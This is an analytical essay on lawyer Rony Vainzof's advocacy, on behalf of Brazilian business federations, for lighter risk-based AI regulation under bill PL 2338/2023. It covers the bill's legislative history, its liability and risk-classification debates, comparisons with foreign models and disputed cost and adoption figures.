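# Rony Vainzof's case for lighter, risk-based AI regulation in Brazil

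## Rony Vainzof, the business federations and the AI bill

Rony Vainzof is a São Paulo lawyer who specialises in digital law, which covers data protection, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Since 2022 he has argued before Brazil's Congress, often on behalf of business federations, that a general law on AI should be light and risk-based. Risk-based regulation imposes more duties on uses of AI that could do more harm, so a program that helps doctors diagnose patients would face stricter rules than one that reorders stock for a shop. The bill at issue, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

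### Career and roles

Vainzof worked on data protection before AI. Brazil passed its general data protection law, the LGPD, in 2018. It governs how companies and public bodies may handle personal data, and a national authority, the ANPD, enforces it.

A footnote to FecomercioSP's *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal* (2022), which he signed, gives the fullest account of his career when he entered the AI debate. He was then a partner in the law firm Opice Blum, Bruno e Vainzof. He coordinated a postgraduate course in digital law at the Escola Paulista de Direito and an extension course on the LGPD at FIA, a business school. He had also coordinated three books: one on the data protection officer, one on AI in society, the economy and the state, and one on innovation in legal work. By September 2025 he had an e-mail address at a different firm, VLK, shown on the slides for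 his *IA generativa e direitos autorais*.

The same footnote lists two posts at business federations. He was a data protection consultant at FecomercioSP, the São Paulo state federation of commerce, services and tourism businesses. He was also a director of the defence and security department at Fiesp, the state's federation of industries, and coordinated its working group on cybersecurity.

### What the federations' members have at stake

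FecomercioSP is a private non-profit body that represents employers and lists defending the free market among its values. Most of its members buy AI rather than build it. The 2022 submission includes a long table of retail uses, including setting prices and markdowns, choosing store locations, planning delivery routes, detecting fraud and automating the checkout. A law that grades duties by risk would probably leave most of these uses alone, but some affect customers directly. FecomercioSP noted with approval that AI can predict what customers want to buy and what price to charge them, and a consumer advocate might want rules for that.

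Small firms fear being treated like the companies that supply their software. The lawyer Priscila Ferreira, who has no evident link to Vainzof, described this worry in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). Ferreira reads the bill as making developers and operators of AI jointly liable without proof of fault, so a small retailer that hires a tool could be liable for defects it cannot control. Ferreira also pointed to fines of up to R$50 million per infraction and called them a death sentence for a start-up. That figure is the maximum, and the article is advocacy, but it shows why a federation of shopkeepers would take an interest in AI law.

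The members could also benefit from the bill. In 2021 FecomercioSP asked for sandboxes, supervised settings in which small companies can test new products under lighter rules, and the bill provides for them. Clear rules would also help retailers know what they can safely buy.

Fiesp represents manufacturers through their employers' unions. A factory that buys planning software is in much the same position as a retailer, but a company that builds AI into the machines it sells could also take on a supplier's duties. Some manufacturers therefore have more to lose from detailed obligations than retailers do.

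### The bill's path through Congress

By 2021 Congress was considering several AI bills. The most advanced was PL 21/2020, by deputy Eduardo Bismarck, which consisted mainly of principles and guidelines. FecomercioSP sent suggestions to deputy Luisa Canziani, the bill's rapporteur (the member who writes the report and can redraft the text). The federation wanted ethical parameters, rules set sector by sector and incentives for research. The Chamber passed the bill in September 2021.

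In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two Senate bills. The commission finished that December, and in May 2023 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced its draft as PL 2338/2023. The new bill went well beyond principles. It sorted AI systems by risk, gave rights to the people they affect, and set duties and penalties.

A temporary Senate committee on AI, the CTIA, then examined the draft. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, produced a substitute text, a full rewrite of the bill. The older proposals remained under consideration throughout, and *Complementação de voto*, Gomes's late supplement to the report, still covered PL 21/2020 and its companions. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. Business saw the outcome as at least partly favourable, and Novo Varejo Automotivo, a trade outlet for car-parts retailers,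 ran a headline about "important gains" for the productive sector.

In the Chamber, the bill went to a special committee, which began work in May 2025. Canziani chairs it, so FecomercioSP was again dealing with the deputy it had lobbied in 2021. The rapporteur is Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro. The committee held hearings until the end of September, then regional seminars, and expected a final report in December 2025.

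The report did not appear that month. On 8 December 2025 the executive sent Congress a second bill, on the SIA, the proposed national system for AI regulation and governance. The SIA would link a coordinating authority with existing sector regulators, such as the central bank for finance. According to *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), a note from the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB), the ANPD would lead the system. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose bills that create or restructure federal executive bodies, which helps explain why the senators' version needed a companion bill.

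In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote on the bill. Ribeiro's report was still unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The Senate's agreement matters because the bill returns there if the Chamber changes it. By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

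The AI bill was apparently still waiting in early December 2026. According to Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*, Motta announced on 2 December three weeks of intensive voting before the recess of 23 December, with the 2027 budget as a main priority. That week the Chamber passed a separate, important technology bill on competition in digital markets, which Motta celebrated in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. Newly elected deputies take their seats on 1 February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules of procedure, a bill from the Senate survives the change of legislature but a special committee does not, so further delay could mean a new committee and perhaps a new rapporteur.

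### His appearances in Congress

Vainzof first spoke on the subject at the jurists' commission. Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the official minutes, lists him on a panel of six about enforcement and the question of a regulator. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights research and training organisation, was also on the panel. Ricardo Campos, Vainzof's colleague at Opice Blum, Bruno e Vainzof, spoke that afternoon on regulatory tools for innovation.

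| Date | Forum | Capacity | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2022 | Senate, jurists' commission | For FecomercioSP | Enforcement arrangements and the regulator |
| Probably late 2023 | Senate, session uncertain | For Fiesp | AI regulation |
| 11 June 2024 | Senate, debate in plenary | Unconfirmed | PL 2338/2023 and Gomes's substitute text |
| 9 September 2025 | Chamber, special committee | Consultant to FecomercioSP | Generative AI and copyright |
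| 8 October 2025 | Senate, science committee | Unconfirmed | AI |

The 2023 entry is based on Fiesp slides held by the Senate. The CTIA was active in those months and is the most likely audience, but the exact session is uncertain. The June 2024 debate took place in the full Senate, not the CTIA. The list may be incomplete, especially for 2026.

### How much of the floor business had

*Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), a Data Privacy Brasil study, counted who spoke to the Chamber's special committee on AI. The committee held twelve hearings between May and September 2025, eleven of them with outside guests. Of the speakers, 33.1% came from business, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the academic and technical community.

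These figures are unweighted averages of the percentages for each hearing, so a session with five guests counts as much as one with eight. They also add up to only 97.4%. The study's tables for the individual hearings give academia 17.6%, which would bring the total to 100%, so the 15% looks like an error. The figure for business is more reliable, since a head count from the same tables gives 24 of 71 named speakers, or 34%. None of these figures measures speaking time.

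Deciding who counts as business is harder. Conexis Brasil, the association of telecoms operators, is listed as private in the study's list of participants but as civil society in the table for its hearing. Associations of record companies and book publishers also count as civil society, although their members are firms. Counting all three as business would raise the business share to 27 of 71, or 38%. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that people dispute the line between the two groups. A larger business share would not mean more support for Vainzof, because record companies and publishers want payment for the works that AI developers train on, while he was arguing for freer training.

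Individual sessions also differed widely from the averages. At the 12 August hearing on competitiveness, four of the six guests came from business and none from civil society. Civil society also had no speaker at three other hearings. On 9 September, Vainzof was the only speaker counted as private sector, while four were counted as civil society. Those four included Abramus, which collects royalties for musicians, and Instituto Millenium, a free-market think tank, so the four-to-one count overstates how outnumbered he was.

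Andriei Gutierrez also spoke for Vainzof's client, FecomercioSP, on 10 June, when he represented both it and ABES, the association of software companies. FecomercioSP's national confederation sent a speaker on 12 August. The list of speakers includes the national confederation of industry but not Fiesp.

Data Privacy Brasil is a party to this debate. Bruno Bioni, one of its directors, sat on the jurists' commission and spoke at the hearing of 10 June, and Zanatta is another director. This matters little for the counts, which anyone can check against the Chamber's public lists, but more for the study's warning that corporate perspectives could come to dominate the debate, because that warning is a judgement.

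Hearings are only one route to legislators, and no one publishes percentages for events such as breakfasts. ABES and the deputy Adriana Ventura, the special committee's vice-president, organised an "exclusive institutional breakfast" in Brasília on the regulatory challenges of 2026, with support from FecomercioSP.

### Whose view is it?

Vainzof was working for a client when he wrote or said much of what he has put before Congress, so it is limited evidence of his own opinions. The clearest case is the 2022 submission, which he signed as a consultant. According to its opening page, he prepared it at FecomercioSP's request, and others may reproduce it only in defence of the federation's interests. The federation's superintendent sent it to the Senate with a separate letter that listed an in-house legal adviser, not Vainzof, as the contact for questions. The "we" in the text could refer to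 Vainzof or to the federation.

Part of the position also predated the document, since FecomercioSP had asked for sector-by-sector rules in 2021. Vainzof may have shaped that request as its consultant or inherited it.

Unsigned texts are even harder to attribute to Vainzof. FecomercioSP's *Marco regulatório da IA no Brasil* (2023), published in August 2023, makes ten points on AI regulation, beginning with the advice to regulate the use and not the technology. This is very close to what Vainzof argues, but that does not establish that he wrote it. The federation also makes its case without him. In December 2025 its president, Ivo Dall'Acqua Júnior, called for balanced regulation with small businesses in mind, as Correio da Manhã (2025) reported.

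Vainzof may still be sincere in these arguments. Lawyers often take clients whose views they share, and a data protection practice would probably earn more from a law full of detailed duties than from the light one he recommends. Still, a text he signed for FecomercioSP is good evidence of what the federation wanted and what he was willing to defend in public, but weaker evidence of what he would write without a client. An argument he has made for both federations, or under his own name alone, is better evidence of his own thinking than one that appears once in a commissioned paper.

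At the hearing on copyright, Vainzof labelled nearly every slide "Consultor FecomercioSP", although few shopkeepers train AI models and their direct stake in the rules for training data is small. They might still pay less for AI tools if developers could train more freely.

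## Risk categories, duties and liability

Vainzof's argument about risk starts from the variety of uses for AI. In its ten-point paper of 2023, FecomercioSP compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that almost every industry uses in its own way. A rule that suits one use may therefore fit another badly. The federation argued that the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, can be prescriptive because it protects a right, whereas an AI law would govern a tool and should therefore regulate how people use it. The paper's credits list the federation's digital economy council as the author, with technical support from Vainzof, so he had at least some part in it.

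Vainzof also argues that harm depends on how and in which sector AI is used. In the 2022 submission that he signed, FecomercioSP contrasted medicine with credit scoring, the automated rating of borrowers. A medical system must above all be accurate, because its mistakes can injure someone. A credit system must be explainable, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, presumably because rejected applicants need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it. A customer-service chatbot can be less accurate and less explainable, because it can pass difficult requests to a human agent.

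Vainzof asserted, without giving figures, that most AI applications carry a medium or low risk of physical or psychological harm to consumers. The claim is plausible for most of the retail uses he listed, such as ordering stock or planning delivery routes, but it leaves out financial harm. Refused loans and unfairly high prices are among the harms that a lender's or retailer's software is most likely to cause.

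Vainzof concluded that the law should set criteria for judging risk and leave the classification to each sector. It is unclear whether "sector" means the industry or its regulator, because one point in the ten-point paper gives the assessment to the sector that uses the AI and the next refers to the views of sectoral regulators. If companies classify their own products, they have a reason to understate the risk. Under the paper, a company that misjudged its risk and failed to take care would still face inspection, penalties and liability.

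### From seven duties to flexible principles

In 2022 Vainzof accepted binding duties for high-risk systems and proposed seven governance measures for those systems. Other systems would follow good market practice, perhaps with seals of quality. The table compares his seven measures with the closest duties in the substitute text that Gomes (2024) submitted to the CTIA in *Parecer*.

| Vainzof's measure for high-risk systems, 2022 | Nearest duty in the June 2024 text |
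|---|---|
| Analysis of impacts and risks, with steps to reduce them | Algorithmic impact assessment |
| Management of training, validation and test data, with controls on bias | Suitable and representative data, with controls on bias |
| Documentation of how the system works and of design decisions | Much the same |
| Automatic logging of events during operation | Much the same |
| Transparency when a system interacts with people | The same, for systems at every level of risk |
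| Transparency in interpreting automated results | Technical measures to make results explainable |
| Tests of accuracy, coverage, robustness and cybersecurity | Tests of reliability, security and robustness |

The overlap is close, but the June text went further in places. It added a governance officer and procedures for reporting incidents. It also called for companies to make reasonable efforts to ensure that training data were complete and free of errors, although no large dataset meets that standard.

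Vainzof also wrote in 2022 that a law based only on principles does not ensure adequate risk assessment. He wanted to combine general principles with governance mechanisms, partly for legal certainty.

By 2023 the emphasis had changed. The federation's ten points were to regulate the use of AI; check what existing law and authorities already cover; keep the current liability rules; keep the current administrative penalties; judge risk in context, on the basis of principles; prefer guidance and flexible rules; promote regulated self-regulation; decentralise regulation under central coordination; reward responsible innovation; and take part in setting global standards. The paper no longer included the seven measures, although it still asked for minimum standards of governance, without specifying them.

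In *IA no Cibercime*, undated slides he prepared for Fiesp, Vainzof opposed setting fixed risks in law. The slides must be later than the ten-point paper, since they cite the G7's October 2023 guiding principles for advanced AI. Five of their seven suggestions repeat the paper's wording almost exactly, so they are poor evidence that Fiesp had reached the same view independently. They do show Vainzof making the argument for a second client.

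According to the paper, the law should not fix the risk. The slides add the word *taxativamente*, meaning exhaustively. This may matter because, read strictly, the slides leave room for a list of examples that regulators can extend or correct.

Vainzof's position also changed less on classification than on duties after 2022. He had already suggested that year that sectoral codes of conduct could define which activities were high-risk, but he later became less willing to specify what a high-risk label would require.

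### Should the law contain a list?

The premises about use and sector are compatible with a statutory list of high-risk uses, because a statute can also sort AI by use. Gomes's June 2024 text listed thirteen, including hiring, access to schools, driverless vehicles and the management of water and electricity networks. Several counted as high-risk only under certain conditions. A medical application, for example, had to pose a relevant risk to someone's physical and mental integrity.

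Vainzof must therefore also assume that risks change faster than Congress can amend a law. Senator Marcos Pontes gave an example in the plenary debate of 11 June 2024 (Senado Federal, *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2024). He said facial recognition could count as high-risk today because it makes more mistakes with Black people, but that better techniques might reduce the risk. He wanted regulators to be able to revise the categories quickly.

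The June text largely provided for this. The SIA could add uses to the list, and sectoral regulators could declare uses in their own markets high-risk or not high-risk, after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. Gomes rejected an amendment that would have removed the central authority's power to change the list, arguing that legislation moves too slowly. Regulators could change the June list without new legislation, so the need for speed, though a good argument against a fixed list, does not count against this one.

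Ana Frazão, a law professor at the University of Brasília, argued for a list at the same debate. She said that vague, principle-based bills either have no effect or leave courts to fill them in case by case, without settled parameters. With a list, companies know in advance which uses will bring stricter duties, and the power to update it keeps the law current. Frazão spoke before Vainzof and was not answering him directly. Her point is close to what he wrote in 2022 about the limits of principles.

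However, a list gives less certainty than Frazão suggested. Gomes wrote in his report that credit scoring had undeniable consequences for people and should remain high-risk, but none of the thirteen items on the list named it. The closest item covered access to private and public services "considered essential", so a lender would have had to guess whether a loan was essential.

Marcos Barbosa Pinto, the Finance Ministry's secretary for economic reforms, understood the text to leave credit out and congratulated Gomes on it. He said Brazilian consumers pay average interest of about 10% a month, compared with about 10% a year in Europe, so too much lending may be a bigger danger than too many refusals. He added that new lenders need algorithms to compete with big banks that hold years of customer data. He wanted to study the effects first and let regulators add credit to the list later if necessary.

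Estela Aranha, a lawyer on the UN's advisory body on AI, disagreed. She argued that credit scoring can reproduce racial and gender inequality through criteria that look neutral, and that checking for this would cost little compared with what financial firms already spend on regulation. Vainzof's approach would leave this dispute to the financial sector and its regulator. They know the market better than senators do, but people whom lenders turn down would probably have less influence over them than over senators.

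### The objections of June 2024

Vainzof, FecomercioSP's consultant, spoke at the same debate. He welcomed some of Gomes's changes but called the text extremely prescriptive and dense. He objected to specific duties on human participation, preliminary assessments and impact assessments, but did not criticize the high-risk list.

Vainzof first criticized article 5, which gave people affected by AI a right to human determination and participation in its decisions. The right applied whatever the system's level of risk, which he argued broke the logic of risk-based regulation and invited mass litigation. In support, he quoted Gomes's own report, in which Gomes accepted that AI cannot always be only an aid to human decisions, because some systems, such as those that protect electrical networks, act faster than people can react.

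Vainzof left out the half of the clause that said the right had to take account of the context, the system's level of risk and the state of the technology. Under that wording, nobody could reasonably have demanded a human supervisor for a spelling checker. He still had a point about uncertainty, because a company could not have known how much human participation a low-risk system needed until a regulator or a court decided.

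Vainzof also asked for the article on preliminary assessment to be deleted. It required developers and companies that deployed AI to determine each system's level of risk before it went into use, and to keep the records for five years even if the risk was low. He said the EU's AI Act had no such duty for every system. He did not mention that sectoral regulators could simplify or waive the assessment.

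Deletion would also have left a gap in his own scheme, because if duties depend on risk, someone has to assess the risk first, and in 2023 he had wanted the sector to do it. A short check with no five-year archive would have resolved most of his complaint.

He also objected to the detailed rules on algorithmic impact assessments, and asked whether a statute needed to prescribe the skills of the people who carry them out. This was a weak example, because the article required only the necessary technical, scientific, regulatory and legal knowledge. Other provisions were much more demanding. Companies had to follow four stages, record a long series of risks and safeguards, repeat the assessment throughout the system's life, involve affected groups where possible and publish the conclusions. Where harm might be irreversible, they had to consider even speculative evidence.

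People outside the business lobbies made some of the same criticisms. Dora Kaufman, who addressed the Senate as an AI specialist, called the high-risk duties complex and costly and said they would favour large companies. She thought the bill was not ready for a vote.

Gomes met much of the criticism in a rewrite shortly before the Senate's vote of December 2024:

| What Vainzof or FecomercioSP wanted | June 2024 text | Late-2024 rewrite | Met? |
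|---|---|---|---|
| No right to human participation for every system | Right at every risk level, adjusted to context and risk | Confined to high-risk systems | Yes |
| No compulsory preliminary assessment | Compulsory, with possible waivers | Good practice, no longer a legal duty | In substance |
| Less detail on impact assessments | Skills, stages and contents in the law | More say for sectoral regulators; public participation comes afterwards | Partly |
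| No fixed list of risks | List of examples that regulators could revise | List kept; large-scale use no longer a criterion for adding to it | Partly |
| No new administrative penalties | New penalties | Gomes rejected amendments against cumulative penalties | No |

The preliminary assessment shows how hard it is to credit any one lobbyist. Gomes considered it important for classifying risk and rejected an amendment to delete it. He then made it voluntary in response to another amendment, from Senator Mara Gabrilli, that dealt mainly with health care. FecomercioSP was one of dozens of organisations he thanked for contributing to the June text.

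### A shop's stock forecast under the two texts

A program that a grocer buys to predict how much rice to order each week counts as AI under the June 2024 text, because it infers predictions from data. But ordering rice is not on the high-risk list, so the grocer would not have needed an algorithmic impact assessment.

The software company and the grocer would each still have had to make a preliminary assessment, keep it for five years, take basic security measures and give staff some training. Article 5 would have had little practical effect, since a customer who finds an empty shelf has not really been subject to an automated decision.

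Sectoral regulators could have waived the assessment, but general retail has no such regulator, so a shop might have been worse placed than a bank to get a waiver. The central authority would have had full powers over sectors without a regulator, and the shop would probably have had to wait for it to act.

The late-2024 rewrite made the assessment optional and dropped the general right to human participation. Senators could still change details before the final vote, but for this grocer the rewrite removed the main paperwork Vainzof had complained about.

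The result changes if the grocer also uses the forecast to assign tasks to employees. The June list included software that distributes work or monitors performance, so the same predictions would then have been part of a high-risk system. That fits Vainzof's principle of regulating the use. Some initial check is also worth having, because a shopkeeper could move into the high-risk category without noticing.

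### Who pays for harm

Vainzof's other main concern in 2022 was strict liability, the duty to compensate for harm without proof of fault. He argued that AI applications differ too much for strict liability to apply to all of them, and that liability should rise with risk. In his view, most applications carry medium or low risk, and most damage results from what people do when developing, deploying or using the system. Even when several companies are involved, it is possible to identify who controlled the decisions at each stage. He also argued that opacity, the difficulty of seeing why a system produced a result, affects only some complex methods and does not stop developers from mapping the risks.

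Vainzof therefore concluded that strict liability would be excessive. It would discourage investment, and companies would pass the cost on to consumers without making them safer. He preferred fault-based liability, with sectoral codes of conduct to guide courts on how much care a company owed.

The premise that AI systems differ in risk supports graded liability better than it supports fault-based liability for everyone. PL 2338/2023, as Pacheco introduced it, took the graded approach. It imposed strict liability for high-risk AI and presumed fault for other systems unless the company disproved it. The premise about opacity is also weaker now, because the chatbots that retailers use depend on the complex methods Vainzof treated as exceptions.

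A consumer advocate would object most to the premises about human error and control. Someone may well have been careless, but fault-based liability requires the injured person to prove it, and that person has the least information. An engineer with access to the logs might find out who was careless, while a customer wrongly refused credit by a store's software has no logs and may not know that software made the decision. Frazão argued similarly in the Senate that these systems are so opaque that people often cannot defend their rights.

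By 2023 FecomercioSP was instead asking Brazil to keep its existing liability rules. Gomes's June 2024 text did so, referring consumer cases to the Consumer Protection Code and other cases to the Civil Code. Vainzof welcomed this as something the federation had requested. It still differed quite a bit from his 2022 position, because the consumer code already makes most suppliers liable for defective products and services without proof of fault. A shop whose AI harms a customer would therefore often face strict liability.

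The June text would also have changed how the existing rules work by letting a judge shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim lacked the means to prove the case, or if the way the system worked made it too hard to show what caused the damage. This would have helped the customer who didn't have the logs.

Barbosa Pinto supported the return to existing law because it lets courts learn from real cases, but he warned of a drafting problem. The Civil Code imposes strict liability for inherently risky activities, and under the June text, judges would apply that rule using the AI law's definition of high risk. He was concerned that any high-risk label could then bring strict liability, according to Senado Federal. AI in medicine would clearly be high-risk, he said, but that should not make a doctor liable without fault.

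When liability depends on a use's risk category, a regulator that adds a use to the high-risk list could also change who pays for the harm it causes. Vainzof did not raise this point in his speech, although it bears directly on his case.

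## Existing law, foreign models and the choice of regulator

In the June 2024 Senate debate, Vainzof asked what existing laws still fail to protect. He then named the statutes he thought dealt with each of four common worries about AI, according to the Senado Federal transcript.

| Harm | Law that he said applies |
|---|---|
| Discriminatory bias | LGPD |
| Use of children's data and images without permission | LGPD, Civil Code, Statute of the Child and Adolescent |
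| Lack of transparency towards users | Consumer Protection Code, Civil Code, and the LGPD if the system uses personal data |
| Errors, failures and hallucinations (false but plausible output) | Consumer Protection Code, Civil Code, Marco Civil da Internet (the internet law of 2014) |

Vainzof conceded that copyright law needed updating and that Brazil needed rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) made for unlawful purposes. He thought legislators could fill such gaps one context at a time, as the electoral court had recently done for elections.

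The table does show that AI companies already have legal duties. Anderson Schreiber, a civil law professor who rejected fault-based liability as the rule for AI, still agreed with Vainzof on this point. He told the jurists' commission in 2022 that AI did not by itself create a gap in liability law.

However, most of these statutes help victims only after they have been harmed and have noticed the harm. The LGPD also applies only to personal data. Dora Kaufman, the AI specialist who found the high-risk duties too costly, wrote in slides for the Câmara dos Deputados that most AI applications involve no personal data. The LGPD's limit is a small problem for Vainzof's point about bias, since software that discriminates against people usually processes data about them. It matters more for a system that misreads the sensors on a dam, because the victims would have to rely on other laws.

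Congress has since acted on some of the same harms. It passed a digital statute for children, which was signed into law in September 2025 (Silveira and Holanda, 2026). In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on AI and consumers that requires transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The same committee approved another bill, reported in Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026), which states that data protection rules apply to data used by AI and would be redundant if Vainzof is right about the LGPD.

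These measures suggest that many legislators do not think existing law is enough. But they are narrow laws for particular problems, which is how Vainzof wanted Congress to proceed. Narrow rules also address deepfakes. In July 2026, with the general bill stalled, Startupi reported that companies faced immediate and severe demands from the electoral court for that year's elections. The court moved faster than Congress, but its rules do not help victims of voice-cloning fraud.

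### Five cases of bias

In May 2022, Vainzof gave the jurists' commission five examples of AI going wrong, which appear in Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas responsável por subsidiar elaboração de substitutivo sobre inteligência artificial* (2022). He used them to show that governance requirements could reduce bias, but they are also a good test of his later claim that existing law is enough.

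Two of them support it. In Italy, a food delivery app gave couriers no proper way to contest automated decisions, including ones that shut some of them out of work. The data protection authority fined the company 2.5 million euros and told it to check its algorithms for discrimination. In Hungary, a bank used AI to judge callers' emotions from their voices and decide whom to call back first. The Hungarian authority penalised the bank for a lack of transparency and for giving customers no right to object, so the case was not mainly about bias. Both authorities acted under the EU's data protection law, the main model for the LGPD, before the EU had an AI law.

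The third case was a recruitment tool that learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked women down. Brazilian law already bans sex discrimination in hiring, and the LGPD covers applicants' data. But the LGPD's non-discrimination principle refers to processing for discriminatory purposes, and an employer with a badly trained tool may have no such purpose. A rejected applicant would also be unlikely to find out why.

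In the fourth case, New Zealand's passport system rejected photographs of some people of Asian descent because it classified their eyes as closed. The training data had included too few people like them. In Brazil, the applicant would notice the error immediately and could probably claim compensation, since the Constitution makes the state liable for harm its agents cause, even without fault. But neither the Constitution nor the LGPD explicitly requires testing the system on different faces before using it.

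The fifth case, COMPAS, is the hardest for Vainzof. American courts use this program to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and he said that data such as addresses and arrests could bias it against Black people. The LGPD does not cover data processing done solely for public security or criminal investigation and prosecution, which it leaves to a separate law. A Brazilian judge who used such a program would have to follow the National Council of Justice's rules on AI in the courts, but a police force would have much more freedom.

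The data protection law that Vainzof relied on to address bias largely does not apply to the police, although constitutional rights still do. Pablo Nunes, who coordinates a project that monitors facial recognition, told the Senate in June 2024 that his team had counted 17 wrongful detentions in Brazil involving the technology, mostly of Black people.

His 2022 paper proposed measures for high-risk systems that included controls on bias in training data and tests before use. Those two steps could have caught the errors in the recruitment and passport cases early, so the paper had already given a fairly good answer to the question he asked in 2024.

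### Europe, Britain and the United States

Vainzof's view of the EU became less favourable between 2022 and 2024. In his 2022 paper for FecomercioSP, he cited the draft AI Act to support grading duties by risk, and recommended a definition of AI as broad as the EU's. He did not endorse the whole draft, since he also warned against banning specific applications and against "command and control", in which the state sets detailed rules and punishes breaches.

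By June 2024 Vainzof was calling the EU model dense and prescriptive, with 113 articles, 180 recitals and 458 pages. The page count mostly reflects the layout, because the official version published that July has 144 pages. But the law had grown from 85 articles in the 2021 draft, so he could have liked the original idea and disliked the result without contradicting himself.

Vainzof now preferred the United Kingdom's approach, in which existing regulators for fields such as data protection, communications and finance apply five common principles under laws they already enforce. He also cited President Biden's executive order, which told federal departments to develop standards and guidelines for their own fields. Vainzof complained that Gomes's substitute text followed neither example.

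All three models have since changed or come under pressure:

- **United States:** President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In late September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping ruled out AI regulation at their meeting, according to Senado Notícias.
- **European Union:** The AI Act came into force in August 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its main high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.
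- **United Kingdom:** The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the sectoral approach but promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. It had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

The American example now looks like a poor choice, because a new president can cancel an executive order and companies that want legal certainty need something more durable. The European delay gives some support to Vainzof, who had urged senators to study the effects of foreign rules before passing their own. A country that copied the EU timetable in 2024 would have faced the same lack of standards. However, the delay does not show that the AI Act has reduced innovation.

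The British model may also be difficult to copy. It depends on regulators that already have broad powers and specialist staff, and Brazil has fewer of them.

### Cost and adoption figures

Vainzof told senators that complying with the AI Act could cost 31 billion euros and cut AI investment by almost 20%. He said a small company using high-risk AI would pay more than 400,000 euros, which could reduce its revenue by 40%. He dated the overall estimate to 2021 but did not name a source.

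The numbers match those in a 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology. The report gave the 31 billion euros as a total over five years. Its figure for a small company was *up to* 400,000 euros, and the 40% was a fall in profits, not revenue. Confusing the two makes the company seem much smaller than it probably is, because 400,000 euros is 40% of 1 million euros, which would be the company's profit rather than its total sales.

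The think tank had based its estimate on a cost study for the European Commission by researchers including a team at CEPS, a policy institute in Brussels. Members of that team replied that the think tank's report exaggerated their results. Their cost estimates applied only to high-risk systems, a small part of the market, and the highest were for a company doing none of the required work already. A firm that already tests its software and keeps records would pay less. The figures are also for the 2021 draft, not the law the EU passed.

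Vainzof also said that 74% of Brazil's micro, small and medium-sized companies were using AI, and that 90% of those wanted to adopt it for various purposes. The figures appear to come from a survey commissioned by Microsoft, which sells AI to such companies. Cetic.br, the research centre that produces Brazil's main statistics on internet use, found that 13% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2023. Vainzof's 2022 paper cited an IBM survey in which 40% of Brazilian companies used AI.

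These surveys covered different companies and probably defined "using AI" differently. An owner who asks a chatbot to draft an e-mail might count as a user in one survey but not in another. The lower figure seems a better guide to how many firms have built AI into their operations. It weakens his suggestion that the bill would immediately burden most small businesses, but strengthens his argument that the government should prioritize helping them adopt AI.

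Vainzof also cited an opinion of the federal audit court, which checks public spending and administration. He said the court thought an approach like the bill's could leave Brazil dependent on imported technology, create barriers for start-ups, make exports less competitive and drive away specialists. Marcelo Almeida of ABES, the software association, had cited the same opinion more bluntly, saying that too many new rights could paralyse technological progress.

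Even by Vainzof's account, the court thought these risks possible but did not measure any effects. Gomes had presented his new text only four days before the debate, so the court had almost certainly examined an earlier version. Vainzof's request for a regulatory impact analysis, which could have given senators estimates for Brazil, was stronger than the European figures he used to support it.

### Codes of conduct and existing regulators

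If Brazil does pass a general law, someone has to enforce it. Vainzof's 2022 proposal gave most of this work to sectoral regulators and to regulated self-regulation, which would work as follows:

1. The law sets minimum requirements for developing, using and monitoring AI.
2. Industry bodies turn these into codes of conduct for their own sectors.
3. The public authority for each sector recognises codes that it finds adequate.
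4. Monitoring bodies check whether private companies follow them.
5. The authority supervises the codes and the monitoring bodies, and courts can use the codes to judge whether a company took enough care.

Vainzof took the monitoring bodies from European data protection law. When a company broke the rules, regulators would try dialogue first, an approach called responsive regulation. He argued that persuasion costs less than punishment and avoids a climate of surveillance and distrust. Paloma Mendes, who spoke for an association on public data governance, described responsive regulation to the commission as a pyramid, with self-regulation at the bottom and coercive penalties at the top for companies that repeatedly break the rules.

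Vainzof listed public bodies that would apply the law, including the ANPD, the central bank, Anvisa for health products, the competition authority and the national consumer secretariat. A council of representatives from the regulators, business, universities and civil society would help them apply it consistently. He suggested attaching the council to the science ministry. It would offer guidelines and expertise but would not be a central AI authority.

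The self-regulation he cited as already working was weaker than the system he proposed. His examples included Model Cards and Datasheets for Datasets, which are templates for documenting AI models and training data. They can help a regulator, but companies fill them in voluntarily and no public authority has to approve them.

### The objections of May 2022

Members of the jurists' commission and other speakers found several problems with this design. Frederico Quadros, a commission member, worried that a regulator might put its sector's interests before the public's. For example, a health authority might accept too much intrusion into patients' privacy to get better medicine.

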